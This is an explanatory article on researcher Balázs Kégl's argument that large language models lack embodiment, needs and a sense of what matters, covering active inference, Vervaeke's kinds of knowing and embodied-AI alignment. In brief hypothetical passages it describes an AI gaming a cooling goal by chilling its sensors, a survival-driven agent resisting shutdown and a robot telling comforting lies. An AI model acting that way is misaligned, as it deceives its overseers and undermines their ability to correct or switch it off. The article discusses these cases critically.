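# Balázs Kégl on what large language models lack

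## Kégl's writing on AI and the ideas behind it

Balázs Kégl is a machine-learning researcher at Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab in Paris. On his blog and podcast, both called *I, Scientist*, he compares artificial intelligence with living minds. Much of his writing is about large language models, the neural networks behind systems like ChatGPT. He thinks these models lack the body, needs and sense of what matters that a living agent has, and that they will not by themselves lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do. He takes much of his vocabulary from John Vervaeke, a cognitive scientist at the University of Toronto. His own research is on the control of machines, a more practical field.

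### Career and research

Kégl has a PhD in computer science and came to industry from physics laboratories. According to AMLD, a machine-learning conference in Lausanne where he spoke in 2020, he was an assistant professor at the University of Montreal before joining the CNRS, France's national research centre. He was a senior research scientist there from 2006 to 2019 and headed the Center for Data Science at Université Paris-Saclay from 2014 to 2019. He then went on leave from the CNRS to head AI research at Huawei France. ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, lists him under both employers.

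Kégl led a team at the CNRS that applied machine learning to particle and astroparticle physics. In an interview for Université Paris-Saclay's *Balázs Kégl* (2015), he named some hard technical questions in AI, the first of which was how to build systems that "can adapt to their environment" and communicate transparently with people. He thought most of the obstacles at the time were organizational, however. He was therefore interested in adaptive systems about seven years before ChatGPT was released.

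At Huawei, Kégl works on tuning wireless networks, cooling data centres and similar tasks. In *Model-based micro-data reinforcement learning*, Kégl, Hurtado and Thomas (2021) set out the long-term aim of bringing reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards its actions earn, to real engineering systems. The obstacle is a shortage of data. A program can play a simulated game millions of times, but a cooling plant cannot be sped up and its operators will not let a program experiment freely. The potential savings are large, since one per cent of what US manufacturers spend on energy each year is roughly a billion dollars.

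Their approach is to learn a model of the machine first and then plan with it. If y stands for the readings at each moment and a for the action taken, the model estimates

p(yₜ₊₁ | y₁, a₁, …, yₜ, aₜ),

the probability of the next readings given everything observed and done so far. Kégl and his colleagues tested this on Acrobot, a simulated two-link arm that hangs from a pivot and has a motor only at the elbow. The controller acts at random for 200 steps and fits a model to the record. From then on, at every step, it simulates 100 random sequences of ten actions, finds the one with the highest predicted reward and carries out only the first action of that sequence. After another 200 steps it refits the model on the longer record and starts again. The best version needed between a half and a quarter of the data that earlier methods had used.

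The 2021 paper also explains why someone who builds controllers would judge an AI by how it acts rather than by its test score, though it is not evidence about language models. A model can score well on a fixed set of recorded data and still control the machine badly, because the controller steers the machine into states that the recorded data may not contain. Small errors also accumulate, since the model has learned to predict one step ahead and the planner needs predictions ten steps ahead. In some situations, a tiny difference sends the arm into one of two quite different motions, and a model that can only output a single bell curve will centre its prediction between the two, where the arm never goes. In the version of the task where this mattered, models that could represent several distinct futures did much better than those that couldn't. Elsewhere, simple models that gave one definite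 prediction did just as well.

### Writings on AI

The archive of Kégl's *I, Scientist* lists twelve posts between April 2023 and February 2025. Ten are about AI or the cognitive science he applies to it.

| Date | Title | Subject according to the subtitle |
|---|---|---|
| 23 Apr 2023 | Notes on John Vervaeke's "AI: the coming thresholds …" | Making AGI rational |
| 3 May 2023 | The case for aligning the AI scientist | Researchers seeing to themselves before they help anyone else |
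| 18 May 2023 | GPT-4 in conversation with itself | Output that ranges from wild to useful and still falls short of a person's |
| 21 Jun 2023 | From propositions to who I am: introduction | Vervaeke's four kinds of knowing |
| 10 Sep 2023 | From propositions to who I am: propositional knowing | The same four kinds |
| 30 Oct 2023 | What's wrong with Max Tegmark's river metaphor | The metaphysical outlook behind the metaphor, which misframes the debate |
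| 26 Nov 2023 | Three paradoxes on art and generative AI | A conversation with Tatjana Samopjan |
| 10 Dec 2023 | On hallucinations | Hallucinations, a model's fluent but false statements, as a hidden support of intelligence and of language models |
| 21 Jan 2024 | Naturalizing relevance realization | A paper by Jaeger, Vervaeke and three others |
| 27 Jan 2024 | Active inference goes to school | A paper by Di Paolo, Clark and three others |

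The remaining two are a November 2024 dialogue with ChatGPT about tyranny and "the anonymous self", and a February 2025 post about couples.

Kégl also published an essay on Medium, "Mind everywhere, embodied AI of Things, and the future of engineering". He linked to it from the slides of a talk he gave to astroparticle physicists on 14 November 2023, *Mind everywhere, AI of Things, and the future of engineering*. The talk's abstract (AstroParticle Symposium, *Mind everywhere*, 2023) describes a phone whose video app predicts what its owner will watch and requests data ahead of time, while the mobile base station tries to serve every phone nearby and save energy. Because the phones learn and update themselves, the base station cannot fully control them and has to use something closer to persuasion. The slides compare the phones to cells and the whole system to an organism. Kégl expected work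 on such systems to "complement language-based narrow AI on the road to AGI", so in 2023 he still saw a role for language models in reaching AGI.

The most formal statement came in February 2024 with *A Call for Embodied AI* (Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl, 2024). The paper argues for embodied AI, which learns by perceiving and acting in an environment that responds to its actions. Such an AI need not be a robot in a room. One of the paper's examples is a router that senses, adapts to and directs the traffic on a telecommunications network. This was a position paper by three Huawei researchers, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, and its claims are shared by all three.

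The podcast, *I, scientist with Balazs Kegl*, began in 2023 and had reached 28 episodes by October 2025. Its guests include Michael Levin, a developmental biologist who studies groups of cells as agents, and Mark Solms, who argues that consciousness is based on feeling. Kégl already named both men as inspirations, along with Vervaeke, in the slides from 2023. The guests express their own views, not Kégl's, but he sometimes states his position in his written notes to the episodes.

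The recurring themes in this work are rationality, knowing and embodiment. None of the titles in the blog's archive is about whether language models can reason, a question that has dominated much of the public argument about them. Kégl published the position paper and the ten posts in the table before OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024, so his written case is about models of the GPT-4 generation.

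### Language models and three senses of "reason"

A large language model works on text that software has cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to a whole text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each one given those before it:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

Training adjusts the network's billions of internal numbers so that the tokens that actually came next in a huge collection of text become more probable. To write, the model picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers then usually train it further on examples and human ratings so that it follows instructions. Paolo and colleagues call the main training "essentially static" because engineers assemble the data beforehand. They allow that the later stage can involve interaction with users, but say this is limited because new training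 tends to overwrite what a network learned earlier and keeping a separate model for each user is expensive.

The formula closely resembles the one for the Acrobot because both models predict the next item from a history, but the language formula does not include actions. A controller's model learns from the consequences of the controller's actions, whereas a language model in its main training is trained only on what people have already written. The contrast weakens once a language model runs code and receives the error messages, because its output then changes its next input.

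A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Asked for 17 × 24, it might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add them to get 408. The model predicts each step from the text so far, including the steps it has already written, so a long problem becomes a series of short ones. Developers train this largely by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. The model tries each problem many times, and training increases the probability of the kinds of steps that led to correct answers.

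Reasoning, in the ordinary sense, means reaching correct conclusions through steps. People use the word in at least two other senses, and Kégl is mostly interested in those. An AI system that runs the cooling of a data centre can work out, step by step, how much power it would save by slowing the fans. It also has to reason in a second sense, by judging what is worth thinking about, which might include the weather forecast or an open door but not the colour of the server racks. If it gets the answer wrong, the servers overheat, which is bad for the company and its customers but makes no difference to the system. The third sense applies only to thinking in which the thinker has something at stake in the conclusion, as when a person reasons about whether the ice on a lake will hold.

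Vervaeke (2025), in the lecture *What AI Can Never Be*, makes his own distinctions between intelligence, rationality, reasonableness and wisdom. He grants that language models show forms of general intelligence, but he considers caring, including caring about how one cares, the core of rationality. Paolo and colleagues likewise compare language models to "an aspect of the mind's reasoning function", which concedes much of the ability to work through steps and reach conclusions. A model that proves a hard theorem therefore doesn't refute them. But if rationality requires having something at stake, no score on a reasoning test can be evidence for or against a machine's rationality, and anyone who makes this claim needs to offer another way to find out.

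### The four kinds of knowing

Kégl's series "From propositions to who I am" takes its subject from Vervaeke, who divides knowing into four kinds. Riding a bicycle, for example, involves all four. *The Four Ways of Knowing*, a preprint that proposes revising the scheme, credits it to Vervaeke and Mastropietro.

Propositional knowing is knowing *that* something is the case, in a form one can state. *What does it mean to know?* (Lyceum Institute, 2023) gives the example "That is a maple tree." Someone who has never sat on a bicycle can know that bicycles have two wheels and that a rider stays upright by steering towards the side on which the bicycle is falling.

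Procedural knowing is knowing how to do something. A rider makes a correction with their hands before they could describe it, and many good riders would describe it wrongly.

Perspectival knowing is knowing what a situation is like from one's own point of view. A cyclist on a wet road notices the tram rail ahead and barely notices the shop windows. A different cyclist, or the same one when tired, would notice other things.

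Participatory knowing, the hardest kind to pin down, is knowing by being a certain kind of agent in a certain world. For a cyclist, this means having legs that suit the pedals and living in a town where the lanes are the right width and drivers expect bicycles. Marlow, in *The Boats in Boston Harbor*, describes it as a sense of being at home, which people lose in an alien culture where they no longer fit their surroundings. A cyclist from Amsterdam on an American highway still has her facts and her skill but has lost her participatory knowing. In Marlow's account of Vervaeke, deep understanding needs all four kinds of knowing in alignment, and modern culture has gone wrong by trying to turn everything into propositions.

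The scheme understandably attracts a critic of language models, which learn from an enormous stock of written propositions. But it only classifies kinds of knowing and doesn't provide a test for each one. A machine that rides a bicycle without falling has shown procedural knowing, or something functionally equivalent. It is much less clear what a machine would have to do to show that a situation looks like something *to it*, and people who agree about everything the machine can do may still disagree about that.

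### Relevance realization

Relevance realization is Vervaeke's term for picking out what matters from the unlimited number of things one could attend to. This is hard to program, even though it sounds trivial.

Suppose a kitchen robot is told to carry a pan of soup from the stove to the table. Moving the pan has side effects. The soup may slosh over, and the burner will still be on. The pan's shadow will also cross the wall, and the stove will bear less weight. If the robot checks no side effects, it spills the soup or leaves the burner on, but if it tries to check them all, it never moves, because the list is endless. Even 100 facts about the kitchen form 4,950 pairs that might interact.

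Adding a rule that tells the robot to skip whatever is irrelevant doesn't help, because to apply the rule it has to examine each side effect and label it irrelevant, which means working through the same endless list. The robot has to ignore the shadow without first considering it. People do this all the time and hardly notice. Philosophers and AI researchers call this difficulty the frame problem.

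In Kégl's own engineering work, somebody has usually decided in advance what is worth predicting. Kégl and colleagues observe that most variables that engineers measure and log are relevant, since people chose the sensors for a purpose, whereas only a few of the pixels in a video game matter for winning. It therefore makes sense for a model of a cooling plant to predict every variable it receives. In a kitchen, nobody has selected the relevant variables beforehand. In the notes to his podcast episode with Csaba Szepesvári, a reinforcement-learning researcher at the University of Alberta and Google DeepMind, Kégl calls what to predict and what to ignore "the most important question of AGI".

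Vervaeke ties his answer to care and to autopoiesis, the process by which a living system continually produces and maintains itself. Heat and food matter to an animal because it will die if it gets them wrong, and these needs direct its attention. The kitchen example doesn't establish this by itself. It is an effective objection to a robot that reasons from an explicit list of facts, but a trained neural network has no such list. The network can learn to respond strongly to the sloshing soup and hardly at all to the shadow, without ever examining the shadow. It is still unclear how well such a learned filter works in situations unlike those it learned from.

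Johannes Jaeger, a philosopher of biology and first author of the relevance realization paper that Kégl discussed in January 2024, goes further and holds that cognition is not computation at all. Kégl's notes to their podcast conversation include two questions from Szepesvári, who asks whether there is any scientific test for that claim and whether computation could approximate cognition well anyway. The notes contain no answer to the first question. Their answer to the second is yes, though this would not mean cognition works that way. A machine might therefore pick out what matters nearly as well as a person does, but by a quite different process.

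## What Kégl says language models lack

Kégl's case against language models builds on Vervaeke's idea that an animal's needs direct its attention. A network trained on stored text has nothing comparable at stake. He makes the case in pieces, across a conference paper, a set of slides and the notes to his podcast. Put together, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Intelligence includes finding out what matters in a situation.
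2. Things matter only to a system that has needs of its own.
3. A model trained on stored text has no needs of its own.
4. It therefore lacks part of intelligence, however well it talks.

The premise about finding what matters and the conclusion closely follow Paolo and colleagues, who hold that understanding includes knowing what a statement is worth as a guide to action, and that language models are "just one component of a truly embodied agent". The two premises about needs are partly a reconstruction. The paper says that language models lack *care*. It also says that future agents should prioritize their own survival and their ties to people, and would learn to value truth by doing so. Kégl's slides from November 2023 connect feeling with staying alive. Neither text says that things matter *only* to a system with needs, but the argument requires it, because otherwise a language model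 could get a sense of what matters in some other way.

*Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026), from a robotics laboratory at Brown University, also argues that language models are still missing something profound despite their fluency.

### Finding what matters

Paolo and colleagues explain mattering through affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for the actions a thing makes possible for a particular agent. An adult can sit on a chair, a toddler can climb it, and a cat can use it as a lookout. A camera system can therefore label the chair correctly and still miss what an agent in the room could do with it. This causes no trouble in chess, where the purpose is plain and the agent only has to pick a move, but in an open world the agent also has to work out what is worth doing.

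The weak point is the word "matters". An accountant can find the entries that matter in a company's books without caring whether the company survives. The entries matter to the owners, and the accountant needs only skill and a grasp of what the owners want. A language model looking for the risky clause in a contract is in much the same position. Kégl could reply that the accountant has a life of her own and would notice smoke in the filing room even if nobody had told her to check for fire. This is a fair reply, but it turns the premise into a testable claim about how well models handle situations nobody specified.

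Kégl's post "GPT-4 in conversation with itself" (May 2023) has a subtitle that describes the output as running "from batshit crazy to informative but not yet human". The post doesn't settle the matter, because the wild output need not come from a lack of needs. When a model talks to itself, each reply becomes the next prompt and nothing from outside corrects it, so small oddities can grow, much as prediction errors accumulated in the Acrobot model.

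### Needs as predictions

Paolo and colleagues tie their proposal to active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. According to this theory, a living system predicts its sensory input and acts to keep that input close to its predictions. The surprise of an observation o is −ln p(o), where p(o) is the probability of o under the system's model.

Take a robot vacuum cleaner whose model gives a probability of 0.95 to the battery reading "charged" and 0.05 to "low". A reading of "charged" has a surprise of about 0.05, and "low" has a surprise of about 3.0. In realistic cases the system can't calculate surprise directly, because it would have to consider every hidden cause s that could have produced the reading. It keeps a best guess about the causes, q(s), and tries to reduce a quantity called free energy:

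F = −ln p(o) + D[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)].

D measures how far the guess is from what the evidence supports. It is never negative, so F is never smaller than the surprise.

The vacuum cleaner can lower F by perceiving better. When it infers whether the battery is flat or the gauge is faulty, D shrinks, but the surprise stays at 3.0 because the reading is still "low". To reduce the surprise, the machine has to drive to its dock, where the reading changes to "charged" and the surprise drops to 0.05. Over a longer period, it can also learn by revising its model. When it plans, it compares the free energy it expects from different courses of action, which favors exploring when it is uncertain.

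On this theory, a need is a prediction that the system fulfils by acting and does not give up. Training a language model also minimizes −ln p, averaged over the next tokens in a collection of text. But the model can only do this by changing its predictions, because it cannot change the text.

Kégl's slides go further and list conditions for consciousness:

- The system is autonomous and autopoietic, so it maintains itself.
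- A Markov blanket separates it from its surroundings. This is a boundary, such as the skin and sense organs, through which all influence between inside and outside has to pass. The system has sensors for its own internal state as well as for the world.
- It is responsible for its own persistence. It predicts its vital states, records its errors and acts to improve, and feeling is the signal that tells it how well it is doing.
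- It has several vital needs, and the organism as a whole has to choose between them.

The list includes the choice between needs, such as the one facing a thirsty, exhausted hiker at dusk when water is an hour downhill. No fixed way of weighing water against sleep will always serve her, because a storm or a twisted ankle would change how much each matters. According to the slides, a system can't automate such choices because the environment contains "unknown unknowns". In the notes to his episode with Solms, Kégl describes feelings as the way a creature with competing needs sets its priorities.

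A language model meets none of these conditions in any obvious way. Its data centre has a temperature and a power supply, but the model doesn't regulate them. However, these are conditions for consciousness, and the argument about intelligence depends only on the part about needs. Not everyone accepts that consciousness requires so much. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach was a guest on Machine Learning Street Talk in November 2026. He starts from the hypothesis that consciousness is an algorithm not much more complicated than the transformer, the network design behind language models.

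Active inference describes how a system pursues a need, but it doesn't settle whether the need is the system's own. An engineer chose the vacuum cleaner's 0.95, and if the engineer had given the high probability to "low" instead, the machine would have avoided its dock until it stopped. Kégl's conditions suggest that autopoiesis could make a need the system's own, because an animal that stops acting on its needs falls apart, while a vacuum cleaner with a flat battery stays intact and can be recharged. But his notes to the Solms episode list "Is autopoiesis necessary?" as a question about engineering consciousness, without an answer.

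People also care about things that do nothing for their survival, and some die for them. In his notes to an episode with the computer scientist Alexander Ororbia, Kégl calls this the "paradox of self-preservation vs self-sacrifice", and Paolo and colleagues concede that what drives an agent beyond survival is still debated. If people can care about things that don't help them survive, then needs may explain how caring arose in animals without being necessary for it in every case.

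The paper's example of social media causes a further problem. Paolo and colleagues consider the systems that recommend posts and videos closer to embodiment than language models are. Designers set these systems' goals, but they argue that the goals are tied to the systems' survival because the systems come under evolutionary pressure. By that standard language models have something at stake too, since companies withdraw the ones that customers stop using. Either commercial selection is enough to give a system needs, in which case the premise that language models have none is false, or it isn't enough and the recommenders don't have needs either.

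### What an embodied agent would have

Paolo and colleagues propose four components for an embodied agent: perception, action, memory and learning. Their network router can illustrate all of them.

Perception turns raw signals, which for the router are requests and traffic levels, into a form the agent can use. Action involves deciding what to do and then how to do it. Some actions are reflexes, such as dropping a connection when a line overloads. Others need planning with a model that predicts their consequences, as in Kégl's control research. Memory includes short-term storage for the current task, records of particular episodes and general knowledge. A router near a stadium might store a record of being overloaded during a cup final. Learning turns such episodes into new abilities, so the router prepares before the next match. In active inference terms, perception infers the causes of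 the signals, action brings the world closer to what the agent expects, and learning reduces the agent's future errors.

Much of the paper is a case against training on fixed data alone. Collecting and cleaning data is expensive, and the data contain biases that engineers struggle to find. Standard learning theory also assumes that examples come from a fixed source that the learner doesn't affect. That stops being true once a system is in use. A video site that recommends more cooking clips gets more clicks on cooking clips, and then trains on those clicks. Language models have begun to affect their own training text in the same way, because people publish what the models write.

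The paper adds that language models pick up correlations in sequences and are not designed to understand causes. Someone who only watches a street sees umbrellas and wet pavements together. Opening an umbrella on a dry day would quickly show them that umbrellas don't bring rain. This is a good argument for learning by acting, but it is weaker as an argument against learning from text, because text is full of reports by people who did the experiment. A model that runs code can also do small experiments itself.

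Paolo and colleagues cite an experiment on kittens, published by Richard Held and Alan Hein in 1963, as evidence that acting matters. One kitten's movements turned a carousel while another kitten only rode on it. Both saw the same things, but only the active kitten developed normal vision. The result shows that kittens need to move themselves to learn to use their eyes, but it provides little evidence about whether a system needs to move to learn law or algebra.

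The authors would replace fixed data sets with simulators, in which an agent acts and sees what happens. They would still use text from the internet, because training on it could give the agent a start, which they compare to what a baby is born with. They admit that agents that do well in a simulator often fail outside it. They don't discuss the difficulty that somebody has to build the simulator and decide what goes into it, so engineers are again choosing in advance what matters.

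The paper's claim that language models left perception and action unaddressed was defensible in early 2024, but models now take in images, search the web and operate software. They also have some memory, since the paper counts looking things up in an external database as a form of long-term memory. The criticism holds up best on learning. Developers normally fix a model's internal numbers before releasing it, so a model that has spent a day on a task may keep written notes but is otherwise unchanged.

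Kégl's slides give language models a limited role in this design. They list four pillars for networks of intelligent devices: predictive models of the system, control based on those models, communication through language models, and organization into many agents at several levels. The devices would use a language model to talk to people "and maybe to each other", while other components did the predicting and controlling. Each device would also remember its own experience, which the slides list under communication. Language models that plan and carry out tasks themselves already do more than this, though that doesn't show that they have needs.

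### Embodiment by degrees

The philosopher Wolfendale (2021), in *Artificial Bodies and the Promise of Abstraction*, warns that the word "embodiment" is "deceptively diverse" and that its advocates share fewer concerns than people suppose. The warning applies here, because Paolo and colleagues define embodiment broadly enough to cover a router, so that it comes in degrees. They expect that personal assistants built on language models could become embodied agents in a world of symbols. A language model with tools goes some way towards meeting their definition. Kégl's conditions for consciousness are much stricter. They require a system that keeps itself alive, and almost no existing machine meets them.

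Grounding, the connection between words and what they are about, may be a matter of degree too. A person blind from birth can learn from conversation alone that orange is closer to red than to blue. According to Piskas, on an internet philosophy forum, the philosopher David Chalmers and two others argued the negative side in a debate on whether language models need sensory grounding. One issue was whether some abstract content doesn't depend on the senses at all. Kégl's side can answer that a blind person still has touch, hunger and a life among other people. But that answer again relies on needs, and the missing sense organs no longer matter to the argument.

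A robot body would not necessarily help. A robot arm in a car factory has motors and sensors but no more stake in the car than a chatbot has. In *Conversation 1 with Nora Belrose*, Levin isn't convinced that "sitting in a computer somewhere means you're disembodied", and Belrose says most of her doubts about AI also apply to robots. An early slide in Kégl's talk summarizes a paper by other researchers, who hold that sensory grounding is necessary but not sufficient for robust understanding. If needs are what count, anyone arguing for embodied AI has to explain how a machine would acquire them, and the four components don't explain that.

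### Hallucination and caring about truth

Paolo and colleagues see hallucination, which they call confabulation, as a symptom of a lack of care. They consider remedies such as human feedback and better prompts useful but superficial, because the model still doesn't care whether what it says is true.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer a plainer explanation: training and testing reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A model with a 30 per cent chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by leaving a blank, so it should always guess. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so a blank is better. Training with this stricter scoring would discourage guessing without making the model care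 about anything.

Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* makes the same comparison with school tests, but also describes classmates who never guessed because they thought it was dishonest. Those children had something like the care Kégl has in mind, since they gave up points to avoid guessing. The two explanations are therefore compatible, because incentives explain why a model guesses and care explains why some people won't, even when guessing would raise their scores. But better incentives might be enough for a user who only wants fewer false statements.

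Kégl's post "On hallucinations" (10 December 2023) has a more favourable subtitle, "The unseen backbone of intelligence and LLMs". The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had expressed a similar idea a day earlier, writing that "hallucination is all LLMs do" and that people use the word only when the result is false (reproduced in Willison, 2023). The subtitle and the later paper can both be right if inventing things is a useful ability that does harm when nothing checks the inventions against the world. Another of Kégl's posts, from September 2023, is about propositional knowing, the kind of knowing that text stores most directly.

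### Integrated and separated layers

In 2025, Kégl discussed hardware on his podcast. The notes to *Michael Levin part 2*, his second conversation with the biologist, contrast computers with organisms: "Computer levels are separated, organismic layers are integrated."

A computer consists of levels that hide the ones beneath them. The voltage in a circuit varies continuously, but the circuit treats it as either 0 or 1, and programs deal only with the 0s and 1s. If stray radiation flips a bit in a server's memory, error correction normally restores it before it affects the program. A chip can be close to overheating without any effect on the text that a language model running on it produces. In a body, the levels constantly influence each other. When cells run short of sugar, the person becomes irritable and looks for food. When the person is frightened, cells in the heart speed up. The cells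 are alive and have their own needs, and the person's needs arise from them.

The notes to *Glen Reuschling*, an October 2025 conversation with a retired electronics engineer, extend the point to randomness. According to the notes, living bodies herd randomness, while machines eliminate it through error correction, and AGI will require rethinking the whole of computer science, "not only the top software layer". This resembles Geoffrey Hinton's idea of mortal computation, in which software and hardware are inseparable and the program dies with the machine. Kégl had discussed that idea with Ororbia.

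The contrast is real, but it doesn't show that integration is necessary for intelligence. Engineers separate the levels so that they can copy programs and rely on them, and a person's thinking may depend on the state of their cells only because evolution had no way to keep the two apart. Levin also questions whether the separation is complete. His example, in Jaimungal's *Michael Levin and Anil Seth*, is bubble sort, a simple procedure that sorts a list by repeatedly swapping neighbouring items. He claims that it does things that no step in its code specifies.

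The notes to both episodes include the question of whether ChatGPT is conscious, but don't attribute the answers to a speaker. According to the Levin notes, if such systems are conscious, "it's not because they talk but because they might have intrinsic motivation". The same notes include the idea that machines may be more like organisms than people think, and mention bubble sort, which suggests that part came from Levin. The argument from integrated layers is more likely Kégl's, since it appears again in the next episode, without Levin. There it follows the question of what would separate "me" from ChatGPT if ChatGPT isn't conscious.

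The remark about talking, whoever said it, rules out the kind of evidence that persuaded the biologist Richard Dawkins. According to Conspicuous Cognition, Dawkins spent three days talking with Anthropic's model Claude and told it that it was conscious. Kégl's conditions would require evidence about what the system has to do to keep itself going. Under those conditions, the natural answer for ChatGPT is "no", but he doesn't give an answer in his notes.

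## What he concludes about general AI, alignment and risk

Kégl's view that language models have no needs of their own affects what he expects of AGI, where he sees danger, and how he thinks about alignment (making an AI system's aims and conduct fit what people want or what is good). He stated his conclusions between April 2023 and October 2025, mostly in brief.

### The posts and podcast of 2023

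In April 2023, Kégl published notes, subtitled "How to make AGI rational", on Vervaeke's lecture *AI: The Coming Thresholds and the Path We Must Take*. In the lecture, Vervaeke advises against coding rules and values into machines. He thinks people should ask what it would mean for such machines to flourish for themselves, and he describes reason as a way of binding people to themselves, to each other and to the world. Both ideas return in Kégl's later work. But a machine that can flourish can also be harmed, and its interests may conflict with those of its makers.

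"The case for aligning the AI scientist" followed in May. Its subtitle, the airline instruction about oxygen masks, suggests that the human scientist, rather than the AI, needs aligning.

That July, Kégl (2023) listed questions about putting language models into robots in the notes to an episode with his later co-author, titled *Jonas Gonzalez*. He asked whether people could teach such a robot as they teach a child, given that it can already speak, and whether each robot would develop a personality from its own experience. In these questions, he did not treat language models as a dead end.

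Kégl's October post criticizes a river metaphor used by Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Judging by its subtitle, Kégl objects to the outlook behind the metaphor, which doesn't by itself dispute any particular prediction.

A defender could answer that Tegmark's warnings don't depend on the river metaphor. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark (2023) compared superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to an asteroid heading for Earth. He argued that people would probably try to deflect the asteroid, but have met the threat from AI with denial, mockery and resignation. In a passage that Quotewise reproduces, he says that the risk comes from competence, not malice, just as people who build a hydroelectric dam flood anthills without hating the ants.

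Kégl and Tegmark do seem to disagree about control. Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024) reports a talk in which Tegmark called AGI "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable" and recommended "tool AI" instead. He presented a choice between using AI responsibly and risking a technology people can't control. Two weeks after his post on Tegmark, Kégl gave his talk about phones that a base station has to persuade, which are neither tool AI nor beyond human control. If ordinary engineering already produces such machines, the line between a tool and an agent is hard to draw. A defender of Tegmark might reply that this is a reason to worry sooner. A base station can refuse a phone's request, but people might not be able to refuse a system much more capable than they are.

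### Setting goals instead of stating rules

In their February 2024 paper, Paolo and colleagues describe the methods developers use to align language models as mainly propositional, meaning that they work through statements. They expect aligning embodied agents to be more like raising a child or training a pet. Engineers would give the agent goals that reflect human values and let it learn by pursuing them, which Paolo and colleagues think is easier than editing a huge collection of text. They don't claim to have solved alignment and accept that the agents would still need oversight.

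The contrast with language models is weaker than it looks. When people rate a model's answers and training makes the better-rated kind more probable, nobody has to state a rule, which is quite similar to training a dog with treats. Paolo and colleagues know the method but say it often produces systems that feel mechanistic and "dumb".

It is also easier to change an AI's goal than to get it right. In their conference slides, Paolo and colleagues say that embodied agents "can be controlled in a direct way by setting their goal". But suppose engineers tell the AI that cools a data centre to keep the temperature readings below 25 degrees as cheaply as possible. It could blow cold air onto the sensors and let the servers overheat. Parents and dog owners also sometimes ask for something other than what they want, but children and puppies have feelings and attachments that make up for a lot of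 bad instruction, and a router has none unless somebody builds them in.

The paper's advice that agents should prioritize their own survival is also risky, because such an agent has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Its ties to people might restrain it, but the paper doesn't specify whether those ties or survival should take priority when the two conflict.

### Asimov's robots

On 24 March 2025, Kégl released a podcast episode with Paolo and Gonzalez-Billandon about the paper. According to Kégl's notes, all three agreed that the singularity, "if even a thing, is very far", and that language models "will not lead there". The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea of the singularity in the early 1960s. He argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design a still better machine, and so on, until human intelligence was far behind.

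A chapter heading in the notes, which names no speaker, mentions "Asimov's I, Robot, and the impossibility of propositional alignment". Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950) is a collection of stories about robots that follow three laws:

1. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm.
2. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law.
3. It must protect its own existence unless this conflicts with the first two.

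In the story "Runaround", two men on Mercury send a robot to fetch selenium from a pool. They give the order casually, so it has little force, and the robot is so expensive that its makers have strengthened its drive to protect itself. The order pulls the robot towards the pool, and a danger there pushes it back. If the order pulls with a constant strength of 2 and the danger pushes with a strength of 10/r at r metres from the pool, the two balance at five metres, where 10/r = 2, and the robot circles there indefinitely. It is following its laws correctly, but the men will die without the selenium. One of them has to walk into danger so that the first law overrides the other two.

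"Liar!" is about what counts as "harm". A robot that can read minds counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells people what they want to hear, which hurts them much more. Its makers could add a rule against comforting lies, but it would need exceptions, and the robot would have to recognize when one applied. A further rule about when to apply the rules would have the same problem. The kitchen robot had this problem with side effects.

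The argument shows that stated rules aren't enough by themselves, but they may still be useful to a system with some judgement. People have written laws, and judges apply them to cases that no legislator imagined. A language model has learned from a vast amount of text how people use the word "harm", so it doesn't depend on a fixed definition as Asimov's robots do. The greater worry is that it may understand a rule and still break it because training rewarded something else.

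The next heading in the notes is about the timescale of optimization and ends with "The only answer is love." An earlier heading equates love with "binding", the idea from Vervaeke's lecture. The timescale heading also mentions Levin's cognitive cones, which describe how far an agent's goals reach in space and time. A video feed that maximizes viewing over the next hour may promote a quarrel that drives the viewer away within a year. A longer horizon would help, but the feed would still ignore anything beyond it. A parent's care for a child has no cut-off, which may be why love seemed like the answer. But nobody knows how to make a machine love people or how to check that it does. Love is also partial, which is why parents lie for their children, and a machine that loved its owner might treat everyone else badly.

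### Social media

In the same episode, the three colleagues agreed that social media AI is already an embodied AI "that is seamlessly rewiring us". The notes don't include a measurement of this effect. In their 2024 paper, Paolo and colleagues explain in more detail that the systems that recommend posts and videos learn almost entirely from users' reactions and adapt to each person. The systems sometimes show someone a video to find out whether they like it. At best, this feels like having a considerate friend, but at worst it feeds an addiction.

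The authors think such systems pose greater risks than language models because they fit so smoothly into people's lives. The authors also see more natural opportunities to align them, since users can influence what they see by not clicking on things they will regret. But this takes self-control, which a feed can wear down.

Suppose a viewer would watch one video for twelve minutes and later regret it, and another for six minutes and value it. A system that maximizes viewing time will choose the first. The company set that goal directly and the system pursues it well, so social media is a strong counterexample to the idea that setting a system's goals makes alignment straightforward.

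One of the speakers apparently wanted "access to the Algorithm at an intermediate level". This could mean more control than clicking on single posts but less than rewriting the company's objective, such as telling the feed to show fewer quarrels and more astronomy. The proposal is sensible, and a language model would be well suited to interpreting a stated instruction like this.

### Later forecasts about AGI

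The notes to a June 2025 episode with the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell include the heading "AGI vs _an_ AGI", again without naming a speaker. AGI without the article could be a general ability that anyone can use, while *an* AGI would be an individual with its own history and goals. Kégl's argument about needs applies mostly to such an individual. A language model might eventually do the full range of intellectual work without becoming an individual in this sense.

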